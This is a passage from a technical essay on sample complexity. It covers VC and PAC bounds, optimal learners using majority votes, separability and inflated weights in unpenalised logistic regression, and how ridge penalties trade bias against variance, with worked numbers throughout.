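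Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by replacing N with the growth function Π. A classifier's true error depends on inputs outside the training set, so they couldn't simply apply Π to that set and instead imagined a second sample.

1. Draw m further examples that the learner never sees, now often called a ghost sample. A classifier with true error above ε makes more than εm mistakes on the ghost sample on average. Once m is at least 8/ε, it makes at least εm/2 of them with probability at least one half. So the chance that some such classifier fits the training set perfectly is at most twice the chance that some classifier makes no mistakes on the training set and at least εm/2 on the ghost sample.
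2. That last event involves only 2m points. On these points the class produces at most Π(2m) labellings, so there are at most Π(2m) cases to consider, even if the class is infinite.
3. All 2m examples come from the same distribution, so we can draw them together and then deal them at random into two halves. If a labelling makes k mistakes in total, the chance that all of them land in the ghost half is at most 2⁻ᵏ. With 10 mistakes among 200 examples, for instance, it is about one in 1,300.
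4. The union bound over the labellings then gives a total probability of at most 2 Π(2m) 2^(−εm/2).

By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, Π(2m) is at most (2em/d)ᵈ when the VC dimension is d. This grows only polynomially in m, while 2^(−εm/2) shrinks exponentially, so the product becomes as small as one likes. Setting it equal to δ and solving for the error shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class that makes no training mistakes has a true error of at most

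2(d log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ)) / m.

Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, gives the bound in this form.

### The bound in numbers

Since m appears inside the logarithm, a rearranged version is easier to use. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, take one from a 1989 paper by Blumer and colleagues. The probability that some classifier in the class has error above ε and still fits all m examples is at most 2(13/ε)^(2d) exp(−εm/4). This is no more than δ when

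m ≥ (8d/ε) ln(13/ε) + (4/ε) ln(2/δ).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 389d + 148. A linear classifier with 10 features and an intercept has d = 11, so about 4,400 examples are enough. With 1,000 features, d = 1,001 and the figure is about 390,000.

Increasing confidence by making δ ten times smaller adds only 92 examples, but increasing accuracy by making ε ten times smaller multiplies the first term by nearly 15. The multiple of d is less certain than the growth with d. With the same ε and δ, Høgsgaard's form of the bound gives about 2,350 examples for 10 features and 202,000 for 1,000. Both calculations are valid, and they differ only because the proofs round differently.

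### When no classifier in the class is perfect

So far we have assumed that some classifier in the class has zero error. This assumption fails when the labels are partly random, as in Ng's artificial problem, or when they follow a rule outside the class. The goal is then to find a classifier whose error is within ε of the lowest in the class, which theorists call agnostic learning.

This argument relies on uniform convergence, which means that training error is close to true error for every classifier in the class at once. If the two differ by at most ε/2 for every classifier, then the classifier with the lowest training error has a true error at most ε/2 above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the best classifier, which is at most ε/2 above the best true error. The chosen classifier's true error is therefore within ε of the best.

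Learning takes more data when no classifier is perfect. For a single classifier, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that training error on m examples differs from true error by more than t by 2exp(−2t²m). For N classifiers and t = ε/2, the union bound gives m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2N/δ). With a million classifiers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 3,500 examples, compared with 169 when one of them is perfect. The difference arises because one mistake is enough to rule out a classifier when a perfect one exists, whereas otherwise the learner has to compare error rates, whose random fluctuation shrinks only as 1/√m.

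*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known rates for general classes. The table leaves out constant factors.

| | Minimising training error | Best possible algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Some classifier is perfect | (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε | (d + log(1/δ)) / ε |
| No classifier is perfect | (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² | (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² |

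Every entry grows linearly with d, as in the first premise. When no classifier is perfect, minimising the number of training mistakes requires the fewest examples possible, up to a constant factor. For Ng's problem, with d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the rate is some constant times 100,000 examples. Ng had 70 for fitting the weights.

The number of examples needed can grow as 1/ε² even when the labels have no noise. Ben-David and colleagues studied labels set by a deterministic rule outside the class. If two classifiers in the class can disagree on arbitrarily many inputs, as two linear classifiers can, the number of examples needed still grows as 1/ε². If any two disagree on at most K inputs, it grows only as K^(1/3)/ε, for fixed d and δ and up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm that achieves this rate minimises training error, but also stores the training labels and returns them whenever the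 same inputs recur.

### Why fewer examples can fail

An upper bound shows how many examples are enough, but not whether that many are necessary. In 1989, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved a lower bound of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples for any learning algorithm to meet the PAC guarantee, when ε is at most 1/8 and δ is at most 1/100.

The proof builds a difficult distribution from d points that the class shatters. One point gets probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1 share the remaining 8ε equally. Coin tosses decide the labels of these rare points. Because the class shatters the points, it contains a perfect classifier for every outcome of the tosses.

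With (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, the sample contains on average only (d − 1)/4 draws of rare points, so it has a good chance of missing at least half of them. The labels in the sample don't help predict the missing ones, so any algorithm gets half of the missing labels wrong on average. It therefore mislabels an average of at least a quarter of the rare points, which gives an average error of at least 2ε. Since the rare points have a total probability of 8ε, the error cannot exceed 8ε if the algorithm is right on the common point. An average of 2ε then means that the error exceeds ε more than one time in seven. Together with the chance of missing at least half the rare points, this gives a failure probability above δ. This probability is an average over the coin tosses that set the labels, so at least one fixed labelling must be as bad.

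With 1,000 features and an intercept, and with ε = 0.1, the common point has probability 0.2 and each of the 1,000 rare points 0.0008. The theorem shows that at least 313 examples are needed, about a thousandth of the 390,000 given by the upper bound. The lower bound is loose, because a sample of 312 would contain only about 221 of the rare points, and the expected error would be 31%, far above the 10% target. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues also prove a variant for expected error. With fewer than (d − 1)/(2eε) examples, about 1,840 here, the expected error is at least ε for some distribution and target.

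The lower bound holds even for algorithms that have unlimited computing power and may return a classifier from outside the class. So although the first premise is true of unregularised models, the bound applies equally to regularised ones. A penalty can let a model learn from fewer than about d examples only if the data are not of this worst kind, for example if a classifier with small weights predicts well.

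### The logarithmic factor and majority votes

The remaining gap in the table is the log(1/ε) factor for training-error minimisation when some classifier is perfect. A small example with eleven inputs and eleven classifiers shows where it comes from. Each classifier assigns label 1 to a different input and 0 to the rest, so the class has VC dimension 1. The input that the target labels 1 never occurs, and the other ten have probability 0.1 each.

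Every training label is then 0. A learner that returns a member of the class must label some unseen input 1, and unless it picks the one the target labels 1, its error is 10%. It can rule out every wrong choice only after seeing all ten inputs, which takes about 29 draws on average. With k inputs instead of ten, a wrong choice gives an error of ε = 1/k, and seeing every input takes about k ln k draws on average, or (1/ε) ln(1/ε).

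A majority vote avoids the problem. Suppose three learners each fit a third of the data, and each assigns 1 to a different unseen input and 0 to the rest. At least two of them vote 0 at every input, so the vote makes no mistakes, even though no single classifier in the class assigns 0 to all eleven inputs. Høgsgaard, citing earlier constructions, notes that for every VC dimension d there are classes in which any learner restricted to the class needs the extra logarithmic factor in the number of examples.

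Linear classifiers are an exception because they can achieve the optimal bound without a vote. Bousquet and Hanneke (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, report that a single linear classifier chosen by a support vector machine (SVM) achieves it. When a linear boundary can separate the two classes of training examples, an SVM chooses the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

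For general classes, no optimal algorithm was known for decades, until Hanneke found one by extending a method of Hans Simon's. The algorithm takes a majority vote of classifiers. The vote is wrong only where many of them are wrong together, so its error can be much lower than theirs. Suppose a classifier h is wrong on 4% of inputs, and another classifier g fits 10,000 examples that were not used to fit h. About 400 of those examples lie where h is wrong, and g is right on all of them, so g probably has a low error in that region. If g's error there is 5%, both classifiers are wrong on only 0.2% of all inputs.

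Hanneke's algorithm recursively divides the training set into overlapping subsets and fits a classifier to each. It uses about m^0.79 subsets, which is nearly 1,500 fits for 10,000 examples. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging, a much older and simpler method, is also optimal. Bagging, which Leo Breiman published in 1996, fits a model to each of several random samples drawn with replacement from the training set, then takes a vote. About 18 ln(2m/δ) fits are enough, or 233 for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

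Hanneke's proof did not apply directly to bagging, because many bagged samples together contain nearly the whole training set and leave no fresh examples for checking the others. Larsen instead compared bagging with an imaginary vote over every possible resample, and bounded how often that vote is close or wrong.

In June 2026, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved that three fits are enough. Their algorithm splits the training set into three equal blocks, finds a classifier without mistakes on each, and takes the majority vote. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most

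10⁷ (d + ln(1/δ)) / m.

Earlier work had established the optimal rate for the average error of this vote, but its high-probability bound had a small extra factor, the logarithm of a logarithm. If the vote is wrong on an input, at least two of the three classifiers are wrong there, so the proof bounds how much the error regions of two independently fitted classifiers overlap.

The constant 10⁷ makes the guarantee useless for planning. With 1,000 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 100 billion examples, while the older bound requires 390,000 and only one fit. The new bound is smaller only when ln(13/ε) exceeds about 1.25 million, which no real application could require. The large constant may reflect the proof more than the method, since the vote could perform far better than its guarantee.

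Voting also reduces how much a classifier reveals about its training set. If we train a classifier on one example chosen at random from each of m pairs, its pattern of mistakes can reveal at most m bits about which examples we chose. Training-error minimisation reveals at most about d log m bits. Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, constructed a vote of five fits that reveals only a constant times d bits, which is enough to recover the optimal rate for the average error.

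Removing the factor ln(1/ε) only refines the standard argument. The factor is 2.3 at an error of 10% and 6.9 at 0.1%, so removing it changes little about how the number of training examples needed grows with the number of features.

### The ten-times rule

Baum and Haussler (1989) applied this kind of theory to neural networks in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, studying how many training examples a network needs before its training performance can be trusted. They showed that if a network of U threshold units and W weights gets at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of its training examples right, and the number of examples is of order (W/ε) log(U/ε), it will almost certainly get at least a fraction 1 − ε of new examples right. For fully connected networks with one hidden layer, they also proved that any algorithm with fewer than order W/ε examples fails on some distributions.

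Dropping the logarithm and the unknown constants leaves a rule of thumb of W/ε examples. For an error of 10%, that is ten examples per weight (the "ten times" rule), or about 10,000 examples for a linear classifier with 1,000 features and about 10 million for a network with a million weights. The theorems support the growth with W and 1/ε, but they do not justify setting the constant to 1. The rule also depends on the second premise, because it uses the number of weights in place of the VC dimension.

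### Worst-case bounds and actual learning curves

The most common objection to these results is that they assume worst-case data. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, write that "real-world data is rarely worst-case", and cite experiments from the early 1990s in which error fell much faster than PAC theory predicts. They also point out that the PAC framework allows the worst-case distribution to change with the size of the training set, whereas additional data usually comes from the same source.

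If the distribution in the lower-bound proof has 1,000 rare points of probability 0.0008 each, a sensible learner's expected error after m examples is about 0.4 × 0.9992ᵐ. At 10,000 examples, that is 0.013%. The worst-case expected error at that sample size is still at least 1.8%, but it comes from a different distribution, with rarer points. For each fixed distribution of this kind, the expected error falls exponentially with m, but the largest expected error across them falls only in proportion to 1/m.

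Bousquet and colleagues asked how fast error can fall as the number of training examples, m, grows, if the distribution stays fixed and the class can fit the data perfectly. Apart from trivial classes, they found only three possibilities: an exponential rate, a rate of 1/m, or no guaranteed rate.

The VC dimension does not determine which of these rates applies. Thresholds on the whole numbers and thresholds on the real line both have VC dimension 1, but the rate is exponential for the first and 1/m for the second. Even some classes with infinite VC dimension have an exponential rate. The rate also depends on the algorithm, because in some classes that allow an exponential rate, a learner that fits the training data perfectly can still be arbitrarily slow.

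There are good replies to this objection. A fixed-distribution rate contains constants that depend on the distribution, which the person collecting the data does not know, so they cannot use it to work out how many examples to collect. They can use the PAC bound, even if the number it gives is far too high. The worst-case rate also sometimes holds when the distribution is fixed. Bousquet and colleagues cite a 1998 result of Antos and Lugosi that, for every d, there is a class of VC dimension d where, for any algorithm, some fixed distribution makes its error at least about d/(2m) for infinitely many m. Linear classifiers on real-valued inputs include thresholds on the real line, so no algorithm can guarantee a rate faster than 1/m for them, and the PAC bound has the right dependence on m up to a logarithmic factor.

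The remaining constant can be calculated for one simple case. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) studies linear classification with n independent, normally distributed features. A random set of true weights determines every label without noise, so a perfect linear classifier always exists. The paper derives the exact error in the limit where n and the number of training examples, m, both grow with the ratio m/n fixed. Simulations with n = 1,000 matched the formulas closely.

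When m/n is large, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of about 0.500 n/m. Logistic regression approaches this classifier on separable data as its penalty shrinks to zero. The best possible error for any method is about 0.442 n/m. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* gives an error of about 0.625 n/m for a typical linear classifier that fits all the training data. The table uses these formulas to estimate how many examples are needed for 10% error with 1,000 features. The three Gaussian figures are rough, because the formulas are accurate only when m/n is large.

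| Basis | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Gaussian inputs, best possible method | 4,400 |
| Gaussian inputs, maximum-margin fit | 5,000 |
| Gaussian inputs, typical perfect fit | 6,250 |
| Ten-times rule | 10,000 |
| Any distribution, Høgsgaard's form of the bound | 202,000 |
| Any distribution, rearranged bound | 390,000 |

So the PAC bounds require about 40 to 80 times as many examples as a maximum-margin fit needs on these data. The ten-times rule is weakly justified, but it comes within a factor of about two of the number that fit needs. All of these figures grow in proportion, or nearly in proportion, to the number of features, which supports the first premise well beyond the worst case.

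Aubin and colleagues are more critical of VC theory. They compare their curves with a uniform-convergence bound that falls only as the square root of n/m, and conclude that it is far from the true rate. But that bound must hold for every setting of the weights, including those that make training mistakes. Their data always allow a perfect fit, so the faster bound of order (n/m) log(m/n) applies, and it differs from the true rate only by constant and logarithmic factors.

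What training minimises can matter more than this logarithm. On the same data, Aubin and colleagues found that fitting the labels by least squares gives an error of about 0.24 √(n/m), even with the best penalty. To reach an error of 1% with 1,000 features, least squares would need about 580,000 examples and the maximum-margin classifier about 50,000. Both methods choose from the same class of linear classifiers, so the VC dimension is the same for both.

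With 50 examples per feature, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of about 1.0%, compared with about 0.88% for the best possible method, so even an ideal penalty could reduce the error by only about an eighth.

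## What many input features do to a model fitted without a penalty

The third premise is that the number of parameters W grows at least linearly with the number of features n. This is true by definition for logistic regression, which has one weight for each feature. The remaining question is how maximum likelihood sets the additional weights when nothing limits their size.

### Chance correlations and their sum

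Suppose a feature is unrelated to the label. Its correlation with the label in a sample of m examples is zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 1/√m, or 0.1 for 100 examples. The chance that the correlation is stronger than some value t, in either direction, is at most about exp(−mt²/2). Among n such features, the expected number with a correlation stronger than t is therefore at most about n exp(−mt²/2), which equals 1 when

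t = √(2 ln n / m).

With 1,000 features and 100 examples, the formula gives 0.37. This is slightly higher than the typical value, because the exponential is only an upper limit on the chance. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the strongest of the 1,000 correlations has a median of about 0.33. The formula's value grows slowly with the number of features, n, because n appears inside a logarithm. With a million features and the same 100 examples, it is only 0.53.

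In Ng's artificial problem, the one relevant feature has a correlation of about 0.78 with the label, so examining the features one at a time would easily reveal it. The risk of overfitting comes from adding up many weak correlations.

Suppose there are n = 1,000 irrelevant features and m = 100 training examples with labels +1 and −1, and each feature's weight is its correlation with the label in the sample. Each training example's own label helped to determine all 1,000 weights, which shifts that example's score by about n/m = 10 towards the correct label. The other 99 examples add random noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the score has the correct sign on about 99.9% of the training examples. A new example played no part in setting the weights, so its score isn't shifted towards the correct label, and the classifier is right half the time.

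With 100 features instead of 1,000, the same method would still get about 84% of the training labels right. Maximum likelihood can fit the training labels better because it adjusts all the weights together.

### Cover's count of separable labellings

In 1965 Thomas Cover calculated exactly how often a linear boundary can fit random labels perfectly. Let L(m, n) be the number of labellings of m points with n features that a boundary through the origin can separate. The result requires only that any n or fewer of the points are linearly independent, which is true with probability 1 if the features are independent and continuous.

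Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. For some separable labellings of the first m points, a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point. Tilting that boundary slightly puts the new point on either side, so each of these labellings leads to two labellings of m + 1 points. Every other separable labelling leads to only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so L(m, n−1) labellings double, and

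L(m+1, n) = L(m, n) + L(m, n−1).

A single point has two separable labellings. Starting from there, the recursion gives

L(m, n) = 2 [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n−1)].

An intercept counts as one of the n features, so n is 3 for a model with two features and an intercept. The formula then gives 14 labellings of four points and 9,902 of 100 points, the same as the earlier figures for lines in the plane.

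If coin tosses decide the labels, all 2ᵐ labellings are equally likely. The probability that the data are separable is then L(m, n)/2ᵐ, which equals the probability of getting fewer than n heads in m − 1 tosses. For 100 points and 50 features, this is the probability of at most 49 heads in 99 tosses, which is exactly one half. For 100 points and 100 features, it is the probability of at most 99 heads in 99 tosses, so the data are certain to be separable.

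| Features per example | Separable, 100 examples | Separable, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.45 | 16% | 0.08% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 84% | 99.92% |
| 0.60 | 98% | over 99.9999% |

The VC dimension of this class is n, so a linear classifier can fit every labelling of up to n independent points. Cover's count shows that it can also fit about half of all labellings of 2n points. A perfect training score is therefore weak evidence that the features are related to the label when there are fewer than two examples per feature.

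### Why separable data have no maximum-likelihood fit

With labels written as +1 and −1, the log loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−yθᵀx)). If θ separates the data, yθᵀx is positive for every training example, so multiplying θ by any number greater than 1 lowers the loss on every example. No finite θ therefore minimises the loss, which approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit.

With two training examples, one at x = −1 with label 0 and one at x = 1 with label 1, a model with a single weight θ has an average loss of 0.313 at θ = 1, 0.0067 at θ = 5 and 0.000045 at θ = 10. At the same weights, the predicted probability of label 1 at x = 0.2 is 0.55, 0.73 and 0.88, and at θ = 50 it is 0.99995. Two examples, neither close to x = 0.2, cannot justify such confidence. As θ grows, the predicted probability for any input other than x = 0 approaches 0 or 1.

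The problem can occur even when no boundary separates the classes completely. If we add two examples at x = 0 with opposite labels, a larger θ doesn't change the loss on them, but it still lowers the loss on the outer two. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) credits Albert and Anderson with the general result that a finite maximum-likelihood fit exists exactly when the classes overlap. The classes overlap when every nonzero choice of weights puts at least one example strictly on the wrong side of the boundary and at least one strictly on the right side.

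A single rare feature can prevent overlap. If only three patients in a study of 1,000 have a certain mutation and all three have the disease, the loss keeps falling as the weight on the mutation grows.

Software that minimises the loss step by step still returns weights, but their size depends on when the software stops. A penalty on large weights restores a finite solution, because beyond some point the penalty grows faster than the loss can fall. When the data in their experiments were separable, Ng and Jordan chose at random among the separating boundaries and averaged the resulting errors.

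### How many features separate the data

Cover's result is about labels that have nothing to do with the features. Candès and Sur extended it to labels that follow a logistic model with normally distributed features, letting m and n grow with n/m fixed. Two numbers describe such a problem. The intercept β₀ makes one label more common than the other, and γ₀, the standard deviation of the rest of the score, measures how strongly the features determine the label. The threshold is

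h(β₀, γ₀) = min over t₀, t₁ of E[(t₀Y + t₁YX − Z)₊²].

Here X and Z are independent standard normal variables, Y is +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β₀ − γ₀X)) and −1 otherwise, and the subscript + sets negative values to zero. As n and m grow, the probability that a finite fit exists goes to zero if n/m is above h and to one if n/m is below h.

The proof treats separability as a geometric problem. Normally distributed features can be rotated so that one feature carries all the information about the label and the other n − 1 are noise. Across the m examples, the values of each noise feature form a random vector in m dimensions, and together these vectors span a random subspace. The intercept and the informative feature define a cone, which contains every linear combination of the two plus any vector with no negative entries. The data are separable when the subspace meets the cone somewhere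 other than the origin. This is less likely when the cone is narrow. The quantity h measures narrowness as the average squared distance, per example, from a random normal vector to the cone.

When the features carry no signal and the labels are balanced, the minimum is at t₀ = t₁ = 0, and h is 0.5, the average of Z² after half of its values are set to zero. This agrees with Cover's threshold of two examples per feature. If 90% of the labels are positive, the best t₀ is about −0.86 and h falls to 0.255. An intercept alone gets 90% of the labels right, so it takes fewer noise features to correct the rest.

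Candès and Sur checked these predictions on simulated data with 4,000 examples. They ran each setting 50 times and used a linear program to test for separation. With balanced labels and no signal, a finite fit existed in every run below 0.5 features per example. With 90% positive labels, one existed in every run below 0.24 and in none above 0.28.

A stronger signal also lowers the threshold, since it makes the classes easier to separate. In Ng's problem, where β₀ is 0 and γ₀ is 10, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.10. With 1,000 features, maximum likelihood would therefore need about 10,000 examples to have a finite solution.

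In *The Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Tang and Ye (2020) proved a similar threshold for several other curves that turn scores into probabilities, and for a wider family of feature distributions, including some with heavier tails than the normal. They warn that the formula may fail when one of their technical assumptions does not hold, as with log-normal features.

Classification can still be good on separable training data if the signal is strong. The classes may then be separable because they really are far apart, and the maximum-margin classifier discussed earlier predicts well on noiseless data of this kind. But the probabilities from an unpenalised fit become useless whenever the training data are separable, even if the classification is good.

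### Inflated weights and overconfident probabilities

Adding features inflates the fitted weights well before the data become separable. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 examples with 800 features. About 95% of the examples had a true probability between 0.011 and 0.989, so most labels were uncertain. The fit was finite, but its weights were scattered around 1.5 times their true values.

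A likely reason is that the irrelevant part of the fit pushes each training example's score towards its own label, just as the sum of chance correlations does. The classes then look further apart in the training data than they are, so larger weights reduce the loss. The inflation of the weights grows without limit as n/m approaches the threshold.

Their theory implies that a new example's fitted score is 1.5 times its true score plus a random error with a standard deviation of about 2.1. Without the random error, a true score of 2 would become a fitted score of 3, raising the probability from 0.88 to 0.95. When the true probability is 0.5, the random error puts the fitted probability below 0.11 or above 0.89 about a third of the time.

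The random error causes the extra misclassifications, not the inflation. Dividing every weight by 1.5 would remove the inflation without changing any classification, because no score would change sign. The paper's formulas imply the following error rates for a signal of this strength.

| Examples per feature | Average inflation of the weights | Error on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.50 | 26.5% |
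| 10 | 1.17 | 23.5% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 20.5% |

With five examples per feature, the unpenalised fit has an error rate six percentage points higher than the best possible classifier's. This gap matters, but it is much smaller than in Ng's problem, where there are far more features than examples.

The fit also makes irrelevant features look important. In another simulation with 800 features, the weight of an irrelevant feature had a standard deviation of 4.75 across repeated samples, whereas the classical formula gives 2.66. A standard test at the 5% level flagged 10.8% of irrelevant features as significant, and a test at the 0.01% level flagged 0.14%, about 14 times as many as it should. Sur and Candès found that the weights were inflated in the same way when the features took the values 0, 1 and 2, as genetic variants do.

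### Why the argument is about discriminative models

With n features, naive Bayes can need only on the order of log n training examples where logistic regression needs on the order of n. Ng and Jordan's proof resembles the calculation for chance correlations. With m examples, the chance that a given frequency estimate is off by more than ε falls exponentially with ε²m, so with high probability every estimate is within about √(log n / m) of its true value. Going from 1,000 features to a million only doubles log n, so about twice as many examples keep the estimates equally accurate.

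Predictions can be inaccurate even when the estimates are accurate, because the score sums n terms and their errors can add up. The result therefore needs a further condition, such as a fixed fraction of informative features, which makes the average score grow in proportion to n as well.

Ng's problem, however, has only one relevant feature. The sum of chance correlations described above is essentially a naive Bayes classifier for normally distributed features, and with 100 examples it would misclassify roughly a third of new cases in this problem. If more irrelevant features were added, the number of examples would have to grow in proportion to n to keep that error constant, just as for logistic regression.

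A generative model does not always need far fewer examples than a discriminative one. In 1975 the statistician Bradley Efron compared logistic regression with normal discriminant analysis, a generative method, and found only a modest difference in efficiency. Efron's version estimated the correlations between all pairs of features. As Ng and Jordan point out, its estimated covariance matrix cannot be inverted with fewer than about n examples, where n is the number of features, so it cannot learn from many fewer examples than logistic regression. Naive Bayes avoids this problem by assuming that the features are independent within each class. If that assumption is false, its error may level off above that of logistic regression.

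Ng and Jordan predicted that naive Bayes would do better with few training examples and logistic regression with many. They tested this on 15 small datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each into training and test examples. The results mostly matched the prediction, although logistic regression never caught up on some of the smallest datasets.

Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, repeated the experiments and found both regimes on all eight datasets with continuous features but on only three of the seven with discrete features. On 16 datasets they simulated, the generative model did best at every sample size they tried when the data matched its assumptions, but logistic regression generally did better when the data badly violated them. They concluded that the two regimes "may not be so reliable".

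This is a fair warning against treating the pattern as a law, but it gives little evidence about how the number of examples needed grows with n. The difference between n and log n matters most when there are many features and few examples. The simulated datasets had only two features each, and on the real datasets Xue and Titterington reported results only when there were more training examples than features.

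Zheng and colleagues tested higher-dimensional inputs by fitting naive Bayes and logistic regression to features from seven pretrained image models, using two sets of labelled images. In all 14 comparisons, naive Bayes needed fewer training examples to approach its limiting error. It was more accurate than logistic regression at small sample sizes in only eight, including all six that used image models trained with labels or captions. In the other six, its limiting error was too high for it to beat logistic regression. The logistic regression had an L2 penalty, so these experiments did not test an unregularised discriminative model.

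For neural networks, the outcome also depends on the size of the network. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on nine text classification datasets, using training sets of 128 examples or more. They compared a discriminative model with two generative types, one that predicted text word by word given the label and one that learned to restore masked text. Among 12-layer models, both generative types beat the discriminative one when data were scarce, and their advantage shrank as data increased. Among one-layer models, every type performed close to chance on small training sets, and only the discriminative model kept improving with more data.

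*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that generative classifiers were significantly more accurate than discriminative ones on three of five datasets, even when the test and training data came from the same distribution. The paper interprets this as a sign of less overfitting. Neither study tests how the number of examples needed depends on the number of features, but both suggest that modelling the inputs can help when a discriminative model would overfit.

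### Events per variable

Medical researchers have long used logistic regression to predict outcomes such as heart disease. To have enough data for the model, they usually advise collecting at least ten events per variable, where an event is a case of the rarer outcome. With 20 features and a disease that affects 10% of patients, this means 200 cases and so about 2,000 patients.

Sur and Candès argue that the rule is "not at all valid" when there are many features, but their simulations do not quite show this, because neither setting satisfied the rule. The labels were balanced, so five examples per feature meant only 2.5 events per variable, and ten examples per feature meant five.

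Their theory provides a better argument against it, because inflation depends on the strength of the signal as well as on n/m. No fixed ratio can therefore suit every problem. The number of events per variable needed for a finite fit also varies. With no signal, it is one when labels are balanced and about 0.4 when 90% of them are positive. In Ng's problem, where the signal is very strong, it is about five.

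Richard Riley and colleagues, who work on medical prediction models, have since proposed calculating the sample size for each study. One of their criteria limits overfitting directly. The researcher chooses a shrinkage factor S, the number by which one would have to multiply the fitted weights to correct their inflation, and usually sets it at 0.9. The number of examples needed is then

m = n / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S)),

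where R² measures how much of the variation in the outcome the researcher expects the model to explain. For 20 features and S = 0.9, this gives about 1,700 patients if R² is 0.1 and about 490 if R² is 0.3. Other criteria, such as a precise estimate of the overall risk, can raise the number further. For a given R², this criterion still requires m to grow in proportion to n.

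## How a penalty on parameter size reduces overfitting

The fourth premise is that keeping the fitted parameters small prevents the overfitting that otherwise occurs when m is not large relative to n. For linear regression, we can test this premise with exact formulas, and they support it well. The effect is harder to explain for classification because a penalty does not lower the VC dimension, which would have been the obvious explanation.

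### Penalising size and limiting it

One direction of the equivalence between a penalty and a limit is easy to prove. Suppose θ̂ minimises the training loss plus λR(θ), and set B = R(θ̂). If some θ with R(θ) ≤ B had a lower training loss than θ̂, its penalty would be no higher, so its total would be lower, which contradicts the choice of θ̂. Therefore θ̂ also minimises the training loss subject to R(θ) ≤ B.

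To go from the constrained problem to the penalised one, Ng points to the Lagrangian of the constrained problem, in which λ is the rate at which the training loss would fall if we raised the limit B slightly. This step relies on the loss and the penalty being convex, as they are for logistic regression with an L1 or L2 penalty. If the limit is too loose to affect the fit, λ = 0.

The value of B that matches a given λ depends on the training data. Kaufman and Rosset (2013), in *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?*, stress that the two forms agree for each particular set of labels. If we keep λ fixed and draw a new sample that leads to larger weights, the matching B rises.

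Any positive L2 penalty also keeps the fitted weights finite when the data are separable. With all weights at zero, the total log loss is m ln 2 and the penalty is zero. If the squared length of θ exceeds (m ln 2)/λ, the penalty alone is greater than m ln 2, so the minimum must lie closer to the origin. The minimum is unique because the squared penalty makes the objective strictly convex.

In the earlier problem with two training examples, at x = −1 and x = 1, the single weight grew without limit. With λ = 0.1, the fitted weight is 1.63 and the predicted probability of label 1 at x = 0.2 is 0.58. The weight and probability rise to 3.36 and 0.66 with λ = 0.01, and to 7.23 and 0.81 with λ = 0.0001. Hastie (2020) writes in *Ridge Regularization* that "a little bit of ridge resolves the issue" of infinite coefficients. A very small λ does keep the weight finite, but it still leaves the model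 more confident than two examples can justify.

### Ridge regression, worked exactly

Ridge regression predicts a number instead of a class. It minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients, and its solution has an exact formula.

The formula is simplest if we rotate the axes to the principal directions of the training inputs, along which the inputs are uncorrelated. For each direction, let s² be the sum of the squared coordinates of the training inputs. Ridge regression multiplies the unpenalised coefficient along that direction by

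s² / (s² + λ).

With λ = 10, a direction with s² = 100 keeps 91% of its unpenalised coefficient, and one with s² = 1 keeps 9%. If the noise variance σ² is 1, the unpenalised coefficients have variances of 0.01 and 1 respectively, so the penalty shrinks the less precisely estimated coefficient more.

Shrinking a coefficient makes it less variable from sample to sample but biases it towards zero. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give the expected squared distance between the fitted and true coefficients as

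λ² Σ θᵢ² / (sᵢ² + λ)² + σ² Σ sᵢ² / (sᵢ² + λ)²,

where θᵢ is the true coefficient along direction i. The first sum is the squared bias and the second is the variance.

With 100 examples and 50 features that have unit variance and are exactly uncorrelated in the sample, s² = 100 in every direction. If the noise variance and the squared length of the true coefficient vector are both 1, the formula becomes (λ² + 5,000)/(100 + λ)². This is also the expected squared prediction error above the noise floor if the features of new inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance too.

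| λ | Squared bias | Variance | Error above the noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.413 | 0.421 |
| 50 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 200 | 0.444 | 0.056 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.826 | 0.004 | 0.831 |

The best λ is 50, which removes a third of the avoidable error. The penalty no longer helps at λ = 200, and it does harm at larger values.

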